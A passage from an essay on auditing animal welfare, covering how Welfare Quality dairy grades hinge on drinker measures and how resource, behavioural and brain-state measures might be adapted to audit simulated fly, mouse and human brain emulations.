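The extra ten centimetres raise the farm by a whole grade, although they probably make little difference to the cows, half of which are still lame.

If the farmer had left the troughs alone but cured every lame cow and healed every wound, the score for good health would have risen from 30 to 61. The farm would still have been graded only acceptable, because its score for feeding would have stayed at 11. The farm with 4 metres of clean trough would keep its enhanced grade even if every cow became severely lame, because its score for good health would remain above 15, which is enough with the five-point margin.

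Botreau and colleagues acknowledged that fixed limits can reward the wrong improvement. In their example, a farm scores 35 for feeding, 55 for housing, 20 for health and 50 for behaviour. Without the margin, raising health from 20 to 54 would not change its grade, but raising behaviour by five points would. They thought the risk of falling below 20 would still give the farmer a reason to work on health.

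### Tests on real herds

Real herds show the same dependence on drinkers. In *Navigating the iceberg*, Heath, Browne and colleagues (2014) carried out the full assessment on 92 farms in England and Wales, all of which were graded acceptable or enhanced. The thirst score alone predicted the correct grade 88% of the time. Always guessing the more common of the two grades would have been right at least half the time, but 88% is still high for one criterion out of 12. In theory, an assessor could check the drinkers in 15 minutes and skip the rest of the visit, though Heath and colleagues did not recommend this. They concluded that the result was an unintended effect of the formulas and undermined the grades' credibility.

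De Vries and colleagues assessed 196 Dutch herds and had enough valid data to grade 179. They graded 16 unacceptable (their term for not classified), 85 acceptable, 78 enhanced and none excellent. They then replaced one measurement at a time with a typical value from the next grade up and recalculated the grade. Giving the 16 unacceptable herds enough drinkers moved 13 of them up, four by two grades. Reducing the share of very lean cows moved 11 up, and reducing severe lameness moved one up.

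This comparison somewhat understates the effect of lameness on the grade, because the simulated improvement was small, from a median of 9.3% severely lame cows to 5.3%. But other results support the same conclusion. One herd graded acceptable had 47% severely lame cows, and one graded enhanced had 25%. The researchers had also deliberately chosen about half of their herds from the worst 5% on a health score based on routine records, including deaths and udder infections. The grades of these herds did not differ from those of the rest.

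Providing enough drinkers made less difference to herds with higher grades. Among the 85 herds graded acceptable, it moved nine up to enhanced, while reducing collisions with the cubicles moved 21.

The largest test, by de Graaf and colleagues, used 491 herds from ten European countries. They replaced each measurement with the worst and then the best value in the data, which made for a fairer test of how much lameness affects the result. The table shows how many herds moved by one grade, out of those that could.

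| Measure | Kind | Down a grade with the worst value | Up a grade with the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very lean cows | Outcome | 53% | 5% |
| Tethered or loose housing | Resource | 38% | 3% |
| Trough length | Resource | 26% | 19% |
| General mood of the herd | Outcome | 24% | 7% |
| Cleanliness of drinkers | Resource | 23% | 8% |
| Number of water bowls | Resource | 11% | 20% |
| Lameness | Outcome | 6% | 5% |
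| Any one sign of disease | Outcome | 1–2% | 0–1% |

Even when the researchers scored every cow as severely lame, only 10% of herds dropped a grade. Adding drinkers and making them longer was the most effective way to raise a herd's grade.

The share of very lean cows can lower a grade more than any other measure. It is an outcome measure, so the formulas do not favour resource measures as such. A measure has more influence when it is combined with fewer others. Body condition is the only measure of hunger. Thirst is assessed from a few facts about drinkers, and hunger and thirst are the only two criteria for good feeding. Lameness is combined with skin damage in one criterion, which is one of three under its principle, and each sign of disease is one of about ten.

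A scheme can thus consist mostly of outcome measures and still give a grade that depends on a resource. The number of measures of each kind in a protocol is a poor guide to which kind determines the grade. Finding that out requires changing the measurements one at a time and seeing which changes alter the grade.

### The 2023 revision

Lardy and colleagues, who included some of the original designers, rewrote the formulas for thirst and disease. The new thirst score rises steadily with the length of trough per cow instead of jumping at fixed limits. If each cow can reach at least two drinkers, the herd gets 15 points per centimetre up to 4 centimetres and 20 points for each further centimetre, up to a maximum of 100. The assessor then divides the score by 2 if the drinkers are partly dirty, or by 3 if they are dirty. The invented farm now scores 58.5 with its original troughs and 60 with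 the longer ones, and is graded enhanced in both cases.

For disease, the new formula gives each problem its own score and applies a Choquet integral to the three lowest:

disease score = *a* + 0.155 × (*b* − *a*) + 0.3 × (*c* − *b*).

A herd that scores 0 for udder infection and 100 for everything else now gets 15.5. Under the old formula, a herd whose only problem was udder infection could not score below about 65.

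To compare the two versions, the researchers randomly generated imaginary farms, changed one input at a time and recorded the effect on the scores. The sudden jumps in the thirst score shrank by about half. The influence of trough length and the number of drinkers on the final grade almost disappeared.

It is less clear that the new grades are more accurate. On 44 Austrian and Danish farms, they agreed slightly better than the old grades with the opinions of four animal scientists, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*P* = 0.061). On the 60 Dutch farms that vets had rated for van Eerdenburg's team, the old and new versions agreed equally well with the vets' ratings. Both tests treat expert opinion as the standard because, as Welfare Quality accepts, there is no measure of an animal's overall welfare to check the grades against.

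*Using expert elicitation to abridge the Welfare Quality® protocol* (2021) describes a more radical alternative, a shorter index that responds to the problems EFSA considers most harmful to cattle. The index needs a disclaimer listing the welfare effects that its few measures cannot detect.

Even after the revision, the cleanliness of the drinkers affected the final grade more than any other input in the tests by Lardy and colleagues, and slightly more than it had before. Their method exaggerates this effect somewhat, because it treated cleanliness as a yes-or-no question, so every change went from one extreme to the other. Still, if the invented farm's longer troughs were dirty, its thirst score would fall from 60 to 20 and its grade from enhanced to acceptable, exactly as under the old formula.

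## Resource measures when the environment is written in code

The water drinkers on a farm determine many Welfare Quality grades, but an assessor who measures a trough learns only its condition on the day of the visit. An auditor who can read an emulation's code can find a virtual trough's exact size, position and contents at any moment, without disturbing the subject.

### What full specification gives an auditor

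Code makes resource measures only slightly more precise, since a tape measure is accurate enough for most troughs, but it improves record-keeping more. The Danish assessors did not check whether the pigs' sprinklers worked, whereas software can log every second that a virtual sprinkler runs, for as long as the emulation exists. If the log is genuine, it also makes it harder for an operator to stage good conditions for an inspection.

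An auditor can also repeat a stretch of the emulation's life under identical conditions. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the wiring maps of one female and one male fruit fly inside simulated bodies, and the software produced exactly the same neural pulses on Windows as on Linux. To get identical reruns, the auditor must save the starting state and the random numbers, because such models feed random pulses to their sensory neurons. The auditor can then change one resource, run the same period again and attribute any difference to that change. On a farm, by contrast, the weather, the feed and the cows may all change while the farmer waits to see whether a new floor reduces lameness. However, a rerun without food or company repeats the deprivation, which matters if the emulation can suffer.

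Finally, two assessors who look up the same value will agree on it, so kappa should be 1. They may still disagree about which of the many values matter. Muñoz Arias kept a register of about 150 assumptions behind the virtual flies. One is a guess that the sensors in the legs send at most 200 pulses per second. When Muñoz Arias lowered the limit to 100, a reflex that resists pushes on the leg did not appear.

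Fully specifying the environment makes resource measures almost perfectly reliable, but no more valid. A value can therefore be exact and still wrong, and a rerun will reproduce the error. One of the simulations calculated its physics in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which was too coarse and made the fly drift sideways. A motor had seemed to be causing the drift.

### Resources that a farm animal brings with it

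The keepers of an emulation have to supply its body, memory and pace of life, whereas a cow arrives in the barn with her own.

| Resource | Source on a farm | What to check in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water, space, company | The farmer | The virtual objects and the signals they produce |
| A working body | The animal | Which senses and movements the interface connects to the brain |
| Memory | The animal | Whether experience can change the brain's connections, and whether the operator saves the changes |
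| Running speed | Fixed by biology | The brain's speed relative to its surroundings |
| Freedom from harmful pauses | No counterpart | When the operator stopped the brain, and whether the surroundings stopped too |

An emulation's running speed can depend on the computer. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) documents a hobby project that connects the male fly's wiring map to a webcam and a small walking machine. An ordinary processor takes about 85 milliseconds to calculate each 20-millisecond step of brain activity, so the model runs at 0.23 times natural speed, and a hand waved at the camera moves more than four times too fast for it. On a graphics card, the same software can run at 1.46 times natural speed.

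If the virtual surroundings change speed with the brain, the model's activity is the same at any speed. But speed matters for any rule with a time limit. At 1.46 times natural speed, one day on the operator's clock contains 35 hours of brain activity. Anyone who writes a rule such as "no more than 12 hours without food" has to specify which clock it refers to.

If the operator pauses the brain and its surroundings together and later restarts both from the saved state, the run continues as if nothing had happened. If only the brain is paused, the surroundings seem to the subject to change abruptly when it restarts. A standard could require operators to pause both together. It is harder to judge whether a pause the subject cannot notice is bad for it in some other way, and evidence from farms doesn't help answer this.

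A model can have a memory mechanism that does not work properly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) let a model of the female fly learn by adding a training signal that weakened certain connections in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. Before training, all 20 simulated flies walked to the source of an odour, and afterwards none did. An auditor using a checklist would record that the model's memory worked. Yet when the researchers gave the training signal without the odour, none of the flies reached the source either. The model could not learn which smell the signal went with, because about two-thirds of the cells that should represent odours were active even when there was nothing to smell. Training depended on the odour only after the researchers cut one class of connections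 to 15% of its original strength.

The body matters because much of a fly's behaviour depends on short loops between the nervous system and individual body parts. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that most neurons controlling a body part receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. *The embodied brain* (2026) points out that a brain model without a body also lacks the feedback an animal gets from its own movements.

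Having the right body parts is not enough. In the simulations by Muñoz Arias, neither wiring map could hold its six-legged body upright or make it walk. The fly walked only with an engineered controller that took commands from a few of the brain's neurons.

### What Eon's fly receives

The embodied fly that Eon Systems presented in March 2026 shows how much a specified environment can differ from the one that reaches the brain. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The body has 87 joints and is based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. The team set many of the rules for the interface between brain and body by hand, and Eon Systems concedes that the 15-millisecond exchange between them may be too slow for some behaviours.

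In Eon's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The food looks like slices of banana, but the fly finds it by invisible taste cues. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain, whereas Eon's software reads only a handful, for actions such as turning, walking forward, grooming and feeding. Separate controllers turn these commands into leg movements. Other researchers had trained the controllers to imitate walking flies, and Eon's engineers modified them slightly.

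For vision, a second model calculates how the fly's visual system would respond to the virtual scene, and the software copies the result into the matching neurons of the brain model. Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it currently has little effect on what the fly does.

| In the virtual world | In the brain model | In the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Taste neurons become active | The fly turns, slows down and feeds |
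| Dust on the antennae | Touch neurons become active | The fly stops and grooms |
| The visible scene | Visual neurons become active | Little effect |
| An approaching threat | In tests without a body, neurons that detect approaching objects activate escape neurons | No escape, because Eon had not yet built one in |

An auditor using a checklist would credit this fly with a visual world. The last row of the table is more worrying, because if a later version could feel fear, its keepers might expose it to a threat that sets off its escape neurons while its body cannot flee. An auditor could not detect this from a list of the objects in the virtual world.

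Eon's fly is not unusual. Mineault reports that the virtual fly known for playing the video game Beat Saber was trained on one song, could not play others and made little use of its visual input.

### Counting only what reaches the brain

A better rule would count a resource only if its signal reaches the brain model and changes the model's activity. An auditor could test this in four steps.

1. Save the complete state of the emulation during normal running.
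2. Run it with the resource and record the neurons that respond to that resource in the living animal, leaving out those that the interface sets directly.
3. Restore the saved state and run it again without the resource, using the same random numbers.
4. Repeat both runs with other random numbers. Count the resource only if it makes more difference than chance does.

The fly in *Fly Rig Anatomy* would fail this test for images that enter through the eye. The signal passes the first relay behind the eye and disappears at the second. The neurons that should carry it onward fire 0.9 times per second whatever the image. According to the project's documentation, many cells in this pathway do not send pulses in a living fly, so they fall silent in a model made entirely of pulsing neurons. The builder now feeds in visual signals at a later stage.

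Other fly models may pass the test. In *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), researchers fed signals into the first relay of another pulsing model and used the responses of later neurons to map which orientation each one prefers. An auditor therefore has to test each model separately. The result for Eon's fly is uncertain because "decorative" describes only how vision affects behaviour, and a scene could change activity deep in the brain without changing what the fly does.

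The second step specifies which neurons to record because a signal can enter the brain and still fail to reach the circuit that uses it. A living fly extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, when it steps in something sweet. In both models that Muñoz Arias ran, sugar on the mouthparts activated the neuron that extends the proboscis, but sugar under the feet never did. The route from the feet is longer and far weaker. Virtual food on the floor would not trigger feeding in these flies, even though it would be available to them according to the code.

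The first step specifies normal running because the starting state can change the result. In Minnick and colleagues' unadjusted model, none of the smell cells in the mushroom body fired if the model started from silence. A faint odour switched on about two-thirds of them, and they stayed on after the odour had gone. An auditor who started from silence would conclude that odours have a very large effect. In a model that was already running, either of two odours left about the same share of cells active, and largely the same cells responded most strongly to both.

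It would be simpler to watch whether the fly walks to its food, but the interface between brain and body can do the steering. In the simulation by Minnick and colleagues, a hand-written rule compared the odour on the two sides of the body and steered the fly accordingly, while the brain supplied a single number for how attractive the odour was. The flies reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% for flies with scrambled wiring, but the steering rule makes this weaker evidence than it seems that the brain was using the smell to find food.

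Muñoz Arias rebuilt this system and fixed the number at a positive value. Flies with the real wiring then reached 23.5 sources on average, compared with 22.9 for flies with scrambled wiring. Minnick and colleagues note that their results do not show that the brain works out which way to turn. The smell of food did reach the brain in their model, but the flies' success in finding food is poor evidence that it did.

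This test uses a brain-state measure to validate a resource measure. The auditor has to decide only whether the resource affects the activity, not whether the activity is pleasant or unpleasant. Once a resource has passed, the auditor can go back to reading the code at each inspection, without repeating the test, until someone changes the brain model, the body or the interface.

### Food for a fly that is never hungry

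Virtual sugar passes the test in the brain model behind Eon's fly. When the sugar-sensing neurons on the mouthparts receive 100 pulses per second, the feeding neuron fires about 67 times per second. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the model's builders used the feeding circuit to set the overall strength of the model's connections, so this response is partly by design.

The fly model has almost nothing that corresponds to hunger. Eon Systems lists internal states, learning and hormonal changes among the features largely missing. In the model, the neurons that release neuromodulators, on which hunger depends, simply excite other neurons. A fly that had gone a simulated week without food would respond to sugar just like one that had eaten a minute earlier.

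The food therefore reaches the brain without meeting any need, so the auditor also withholds the resource for a long period and checks whether the emulation's response to it changes. A hungry animal responds more strongly to food. If an emulation does not, the auditor should mark hunger as "not applicable" and leave it out of the score. Full marks would be misleading, and so would a substitute like the one Welfare Quality uses in place of its missing temperature score, which gives farms credit for something nobody measured.

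The sugar could still have some value. If the model felt anything, it might enjoy a sweet taste without being hungry, as people enjoy dessert after a large meal. An auditor could then list sugar as a source of pleasure but not as relief from hunger.

The taste of water triggers feeding movements in a thirsty fly, but in the model of Minnick and colleagues, the feeding neuron did not fire in response to water alone. A dish of virtual water would therefore fail even the first test, at least for that neuron.

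An emulated mammal could have the opposite problem. Suppose the builders of an emulated cow reproduced the circuits that create thirst but not the signals from mouth, gut and blood that end it. The cow could drink from a virtual trough all day and remain thirsty. The trough would score full marks on a resource measure, and the test for received signals would detect the taste of water. The auditor would find the fault only by checking whether drinking reduced the activity of the thirst circuits.

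### Borrowing a standard from living animals

Both tests rely on knowledge of the living animal, such as which neurons respond to sugar and how hunger changes the response. The standard also relies on this knowledge, because the code shows how much space an emulated hen has but not how much is enough.

Semantic modelling, which converts published findings into scores for housing, is the most systematic way to turn studies of living animals into a standard. *Semantic modelling of animal welfare explained* (Benthin, Kauselmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called ANyWEL that is meant to work for any farmed species. It suits emulations in one respect, because it needs only a description of the housing, and the code for an emulation's housing describes it exactly.

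A modeller first divides the housing into attributes, such as group size or the toys provided. Published comparisons then rank the options for each attribute from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The same comparisons determine the attribute's weight, which grows with the size and variety of the effects that researchers have found. The overall score is a weighted average:

score = Σ (weight × option score) / Σ weights.

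Benthin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the anYmal, an invented species with invented research findings. In a choice test, anYmals strongly preferred ropes to balls and balls to chains. This gives 3 points for ropes and 1 point against chains. Chains also injured the animals' teeth, which adds 1 point, and their mouths, which adds only 0.2 because the mouth injuries are a second sign of pain. The weight of the toys is therefore 3 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 5.2. The other two weights in the table follow from the totals the researchers report.

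| Attribute | Weight | Intensive | Semi-intensive | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 22.6 | 15 animals: 1 | 8 animals: 0.5 | 3 animals: 0 |
| Space per animal | 5.1 | 1 m²: 1 | 1 m²: 1 | 5 m²: 0 |
| Toy | 5.2 | Chain: 0 | Ball: 0.5 | Ball: 0.5 |
| Overall score | | 27.7 / 32.9 = 0.84 | 19.0 / 32.9 = 0.58 | 2.6 / 32.9 = 0.08 |

The roomy, extensive system ranks last because, in the invented studies, anYmals like crowds and fight in small groups. The example is useful for emulations because intuition about what a simulated animal needs could be just as wrong.

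Even for a real species, the resulting score would be a prediction. Benthin and colleagues call it "welfare potential" because they assume that the farmer manages the housing well, and they recommend checking such scores against assessments of actual farms. Nobody has yet used the new framework to build a complete model for a real species.

Applying weights from living animals to an emulation requires further assumptions, including that each attribute reaches the brain as it does in the animal, which the test above can check, and that it does good or harm in the same way. Of the nine findings on group size in anYmals, one concerns what the animals want. They pushed open a 200-kilogram gate to leave a group of three and join a group of 15. The other eight concern fighting, injuries, cold and disease. An emulated anYmal whose virtual body could not be wounded, chilled or infected would avoid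 most of this harm, so group size should carry much less weight.

This could change the ranking. Without the injuries from chains, the weight given to toys falls from 5.2 to about 4. If the weight given to group size also fell below 4, semi-intensive housing would rank above intensive housing. The framework gives 1, 3 or 5 points for evidence that animals will work for something, so the result could depend on how a modeller scored the experiment with the gate. Findings about preferences are the most likely to carry over because they depend mainly on the brain, but they will do so only if the emulation reproduces the relevant circuits.

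Applying a farm welfare model to emulations would also assume that its list of attributes is complete, but the list would omit running speed, pauses, memory and the interface. In earlier models of this kind, most of which had more than 30 attributes, the overall scores hardly changed when researchers gave every attribute the same weight. Benthin and colleagues take this to mean that disputes about weights may matter less than the number of attributes.

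Even if these resources were added to the list, they would tend to get low weights because little research has been done on them. ANyWEL lets modellers use expert opinion where studies are missing, but counts it for much less than a study. An expert judgement that a resource has a large effect scores 0.4 points, while a single choice test can score 3. The speed at which an emulation runs would therefore get very little weight even if it mattered enormously. Better evidence on these resources would have to come from the behaviour and brain activity of emulations, because nobody can run a living animal at a quarter of its natural speed or stop it for a week and restart it.

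## Outcome measures from an emulation's behaviour and simulated brain

Farm auditors rely heavily on how animals walk, because researchers have used local anaesthetic to show that pain causes most abnormal gaits in cattle. An auditor could score a virtual body's gait on the same scale, but whether the score indicated pain would depend on what produces the gait.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

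For *The digital sphinx* (Brunton and colleagues, 2026), neuroscientists at the University of Washington deliberately connected a model of a worm's brain to the body of a simulated fruit fly. The model had the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with connection strengths based on the worm's wiring map. The fly's six legs had 42 actuators, which served as muscles. Signals from 148 sensors of the fly's posture went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in a random mix, so a neuron that detects smells in a living worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee.

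The team placed an artificial neural network, called a decoder, between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. They trained only the decoder and left the worm's wiring as it was. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for getting closer to a goal, in this case copying the joint movements of real walking flies.

The sphinx walked very much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole nervous system. The team argues that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the decoder.

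An auditor who checked this simulated fly for lameness would find none. If the team had trained the decoder on flies with an injured leg, the simulated fly would presumably have limped, even though its worm network would be the same and there would be no more reason to think that anything hurt. Its gait, whether normal or abnormal, may therefore reveal nothing about the brain model.

The team had not tried a random network, and one reviewer for the journal eLife asked them to. Another pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Other behaviours, such as navigating by sight, might be harder to produce with the wrong brain. A third reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. An auditor would not have that knowledge, because an operator will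 present a fly's brain in a fly's body.

### Swapping the brain model

Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the sphinx points to an important control, which is to check whether a randomly connected network produces the same behaviour. An auditor could adapt this control to any welfare indicator.

1. Record the indicator under two conditions that should differ in welfare, such as a comfortable and an uncomfortable floor.
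2. Replace the brain model with wrong networks. One should keep each neuron's number of connections but scramble its partners, and another should be entirely random.
3. Retrain the interface and the cell settings for each wrong network as thoroughly as the operator did for the original.
4. Compare how much the indicator differs between the two floors with each network.

If a wrong network gives the same difference between the floors, the indicator reflects the body, the interface or the training, and the auditor should drop it. Success in finding food would fail this test in the odour model that Muñoz Arias rebuilt, where flies with scrambled wiring did almost as well as the others. If the difference disappears with the wrong networks, the brain model contributes to the indicator, but the indicator may still not measure welfare.

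Retraining matters because operators usually adjust a model's settings to suit the real wiring, so a replacement has to run on settings chosen for a different wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, measured this effect in a model of the fly's visual system that estimates motion in videos. A model that has learned nothing has an error of 5.77, and the real wiring had an error of 5.25. Liu then mirrored the network by reversing the direction of every connection's offset in space. The mirrored network can reach an error of about 5.36 with suitable settings, but with the original settings its error was 7.01, much worse than the 5.74 of a network with scrambled connections. After 20,000 further training steps, the mirrored network still did worse than the scrambled one.

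If an auditor swapped in the mirrored network without retraining, the indicator would collapse because the network and its settings no longer matched, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the indicator depends on the original brain model. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem. After five training steps, a network with a fly's wiring had an error of 0.514, compared with 0.698 for a random one. But both networks started from settings learned on the real wiring, and the random one did not preserve each neuron's number of connections. According to Liu, the early advantage disappears when both flaws are fixed.

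Even tuning each network separately can mislead if it produces settings that no living animal has. Liu also modelled the mushroom body and scored how well the model remembered which of 60 odours came with reward or punishment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real wiring from the smell cells to the output neurons scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version, whether Liu tuned the settings on the real wiring alone or on each network separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with what is known about one type of smell cell, the shuffled version scored 0.09 higher.

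Imaging of living flies suggests that this cell type makes up about 44% of the active smell cells. With the share near that value, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only one of 120 sets of settings. Liu attributes this to something missing from the model and does not treat it as evidence against the fly's wiring.

Flies use largely separate groups of dopamine neurons for reward and punishment, and mixing up these neurons' connections made learning worse under every method of tuning. An indicator based on learned approach and avoidance is therefore more likely to pass a fair swap than one based on gait.

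### Whether a fly needs a fly's brain to walk

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did run this kind of comparison in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. Their controller, FlyGM, uses the wiring map of a whole fly brain to move a simulated body. It learned to walk by imitating an ordinary artificial network that could already walk, then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained several other networks in the same way and measured how far the body's orientation strayed from its target.

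| Network | Error when walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in a fast turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring (FlyGM) | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Scrambled, with the same number of connections per neuron | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Entirely random | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

The fly's wiring did best in every condition, so it contributes something to the control of walking. But the scrambled network also steered the fly in roughly the right direction. An auditor who counted any fly with an error below 10° on a straight path as sound would pass the scrambled network, along with an artificial network that has no fly neurons. Only the exact size of the error distinguishes the fly's wiring from the other networks, and small differences in steering are a weak sign of welfare.

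FlyGM also walks well despite containing biological errors. The researchers counted every connection that uses glutamate as excitatory, although Liu describes neurons in the fly's compass circuit that release glutamate and inhibit their targets. FlyGM's interface also sends the same compressed mixture of sight, touch and posture to all sensory neurons, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude from activity in a touch neuron that something had touched the fly.

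### Preference tests

An auditor can let an emulation choose between options instead of judging how it moves. In a preference test, the subject gets access to two options and the researcher records which one it takes. In a stronger version, the researcher makes the preferred option harder and harder to reach, for example by making a door heavier, and records how much effort the subject will make before it gives up. Unlike a free choice, this shows how much the option matters to the subject.

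Emulations would make such tests easier in some ways. The auditor can save the state before the choice and offer the same two pens a thousand times, swapping left and right, without the subject growing tired or remembering the earlier trials. If it chose the larger pen 900 times, the estimate of 90% would have a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.01.

A thousand runs from the same saved state measure an emulated hen's choice very precisely, but only for one subject at one moment. They are not equivalent to testing a thousand hens, and the auditor can't learn from them what the emulation would choose when hungry or after a month in the larger pen. The auditor would learn more from 50 saved states spread over several weeks, with 20 runs from each.

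Auditors need to take particular care with the effort that a test demands. A living animal that pushes a heavy door uses energy and strains its muscles. A virtual door can be heavy in the physics software but take the emulation no effort to push, because the interface sends no signal of effort or the brain model has no mechanism for fatigue. An emulation that pushed such a door for hours would seem desperate to get through, when it simply had no reason to stop. Before relying on the test, the auditor should check that signals of effort reach the brain and that the emulation avoids the effort when there is nothing behind the door.

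The choice must also come from the brain model. A hand-written steering rule can turn a virtual fly towards any odour its programmer has marked as attractive, so preference tests should go through the network swap like any other indicator. The auditor can also check whether an experience changes an unrelated behaviour. *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (Kauvar, Richman and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice were less keen to seek rewards for some time after a series of air puffs to the eye. An interface rule that makes an emulation turn away from air puffs would not produce this change unless somebody had programmed it separately.

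Preferences are only a partial guide to welfare. A choice between two pens shows which one the subject likes better, but both may be bad. Animals and people also choose things that harm them later, so an auditor should compare an emulation's choices with longer-term outcomes.

### Self-report from an emulated person

An auditor could ask an emulated human how it feels. This would avoid much of the guesswork in animal auditing, but only if the answer came from the emulated brain. A language model trained on the person's diary could also report a headache. Even if the operator connects an emulated brain to a trained speech decoder, the answer could come from the decoder, which may have learned what such a person would usually say.

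A blind test could help tell these cases apart. The interface would apply different levels of warmth to the virtual hand, in an order that neither the emulation nor the interviewer knew, and the emulation would rate each one from 0 to 100. The ratings should follow the warmth. The auditor would then replace the emulated brain with a random network, retrain the speech decoder and repeat the test. If the ratings still followed the warmth, the decoder could be getting the information without using the emulated brain, and the original ratings would be poor evidence of what the emulation felt.

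The living original could take the same test before the scan. A close match between the two sets of ratings would support the emulation's reports, although people's ratings of the same stimulus vary from day to day. An emulation that depends on its operator might hesitate to complain, as employees do, so the auditor should interview it in private.

Developers have tried preference tests and interviews on language models, which is the closest existing practice to auditing an emulation this way. In May 2025 Anthropic published a welfare assessment of its model Claude Opus 4 that included choices between tasks, interviews with the model and a search of its conversations for apparent distress. The model tended to avoid harmful tasks, but Anthropic stressed that it did not know whether the model had any welfare to assess. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses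 something closer to a brain-state measure. It reports that a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has internal representations of emotion concepts, and shows that these influence what the model writes. Because language models learn from human writing, they would talk about feelings whether or not they had any. An emulation built from a brain scan would not have this problem, unless its operator added a language model to help it speak.

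### Reading the simulated brain

Two models can behave alike and work very differently inside. Liu cites an earlier set of 50 trained models of fly vision in which two groups performed almost equally well, with errors of 5.297 and 5.316. One type of motion-sensitive neuron responded most to movement in one direction in the first group and to movement in the opposite direction in the second. An auditor who saw only the models' performance could not have told the groups apart.

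Brain-state measures could reveal such differences. A researcher studying a living brain has to choose where to put a limited number of probes. In Kauvar's study, doctors had placed the electrodes in epilepsy patients according to clinical need, and the mice had three or four probes each. An auditor of an emulation can record every simulated neuron at every step without surgery.

The auditor can also test what a pattern of activity causes. Suppose a group of neurons becomes active whenever an emulated mouse hides in a corner. The activity might cause the hiding, result from it, or share a cause with it. The auditor can restore the emulation to its state just before the mouse hid, silence those neurons and run it again. If the mouse no longer hides but otherwise moves normally, the neurons probably help cause the hiding. They could still be part of a circuit for seeking shelter that has nothing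 to do with fear.

To turn activity into a welfare measure, the auditor needs a readout, a formula that converts the activity into a score. The simplest kind is a weighted sum,

score = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> × *a*<sub>i</sub>,

where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the activity of neuron *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. The software supplies every *a*<sub>i</sub>. The weights have to come from living brains in which researchers have independent evidence of how the subject feels.

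### Calibrating a readout on people and mice

The study by Kauvar and colleagues comes close to what such a calibration would require. They used puffs of air because these are safe, easy to time and unpleasant for both people and mice. Each puff triggers a fast reflex blink, then a longer, partial closing of the eye. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that blunts emotions at low doses, left the blink and the awareness of the puffs intact but shortened or weakened the later eye closure. People given ketamine also largely stopped describing the puffs as unpleasant.

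Mice showed the same two-part response as people, and ketamine changed it in the same way. Full anaesthesia abolished both parts. The researchers took the later eye closure as a sign of emotion in both species. In people, what the participants said supported this interpretation.

The brain recordings also had two parts. Activity spread quickly through most of the brain after each puff, and a slower pattern then persisted in many regions. Ketamine left the fast activity intact but shortened the persistent activity. The researchers tracked the persistent activity with a weighted sum like the one above, giving more weight to neurons or electrodes that were more active during the later response than before the puff.

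In mice, the persistent activity built up over a series of eight puffs and took tens of seconds to fade. The researchers could reproduce the effect of ketamine in a mathematical model by changing only the speed of this decay. A simplified version of the model shows why the speed matters so much. If each puff adds an amount *S*, the puffs come *T* seconds apart and the activity decays with a time constant *τ*, the level just after the *n*th puff is

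*S* × (1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = e<sup>−*T*/*τ*</sup>.

In an invented example with puffs 5 seconds apart and a time constant of 10 seconds, the level after eight puffs is about 2.5 *S*. With a time constant of 2 seconds, it is about 1.1 *S*, hardly more than after one puff. An emulation whose neurons recovered slightly too fast or too slowly would therefore give a misleading score, even if its immediate response to each puff were perfect.

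The selection of patients limits what an auditor could learn from the study. Of 14 patients who received comparable doses of ketamine, the researchers analysed the brain recordings of only the seven in whom ketamine clearly changed the later eye closure and the response then recovered. Some of the others responded little to ketamine, perhaps because of their epilepsy drugs, and some may have got used to the puffs. This selection makes sense for finding out how the drug works, but it leaves open how well the pattern would track emotion in the other seven.

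Some activity also persisted after mice heard a neutral tone, though for less time than after a puff, and ketamine shortened it too. An auditor relying on persistence alone could mistake an event that merely holds an animal's attention for one that distresses it. The calibration has to include neutral and pleasant events about as strong as the unpleasant ones, so that the weights reflect whether an event is good or bad and not just how strong it is.

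Research on pain offers more specific candidates. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2024) reports that nerve injury in mice caused a lasting change in the activity of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in the unpleasantness of pain. Morphine reversed the change and reduced behaviours such as guarding the injured limb, but left reflexes intact. People on morphine often say that they still feel the pain but mind it less. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* identifies two neighbouring groups of neurons in mice with a form of facial pain. One carries the pain signal, and the other, active slightly later, drives the accompanying anxiety. An auditor who could read single neurons could follow the second group alone, which no brain scan of a living person can do.

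Together these studies suggest a procedure for an emulated mouse.

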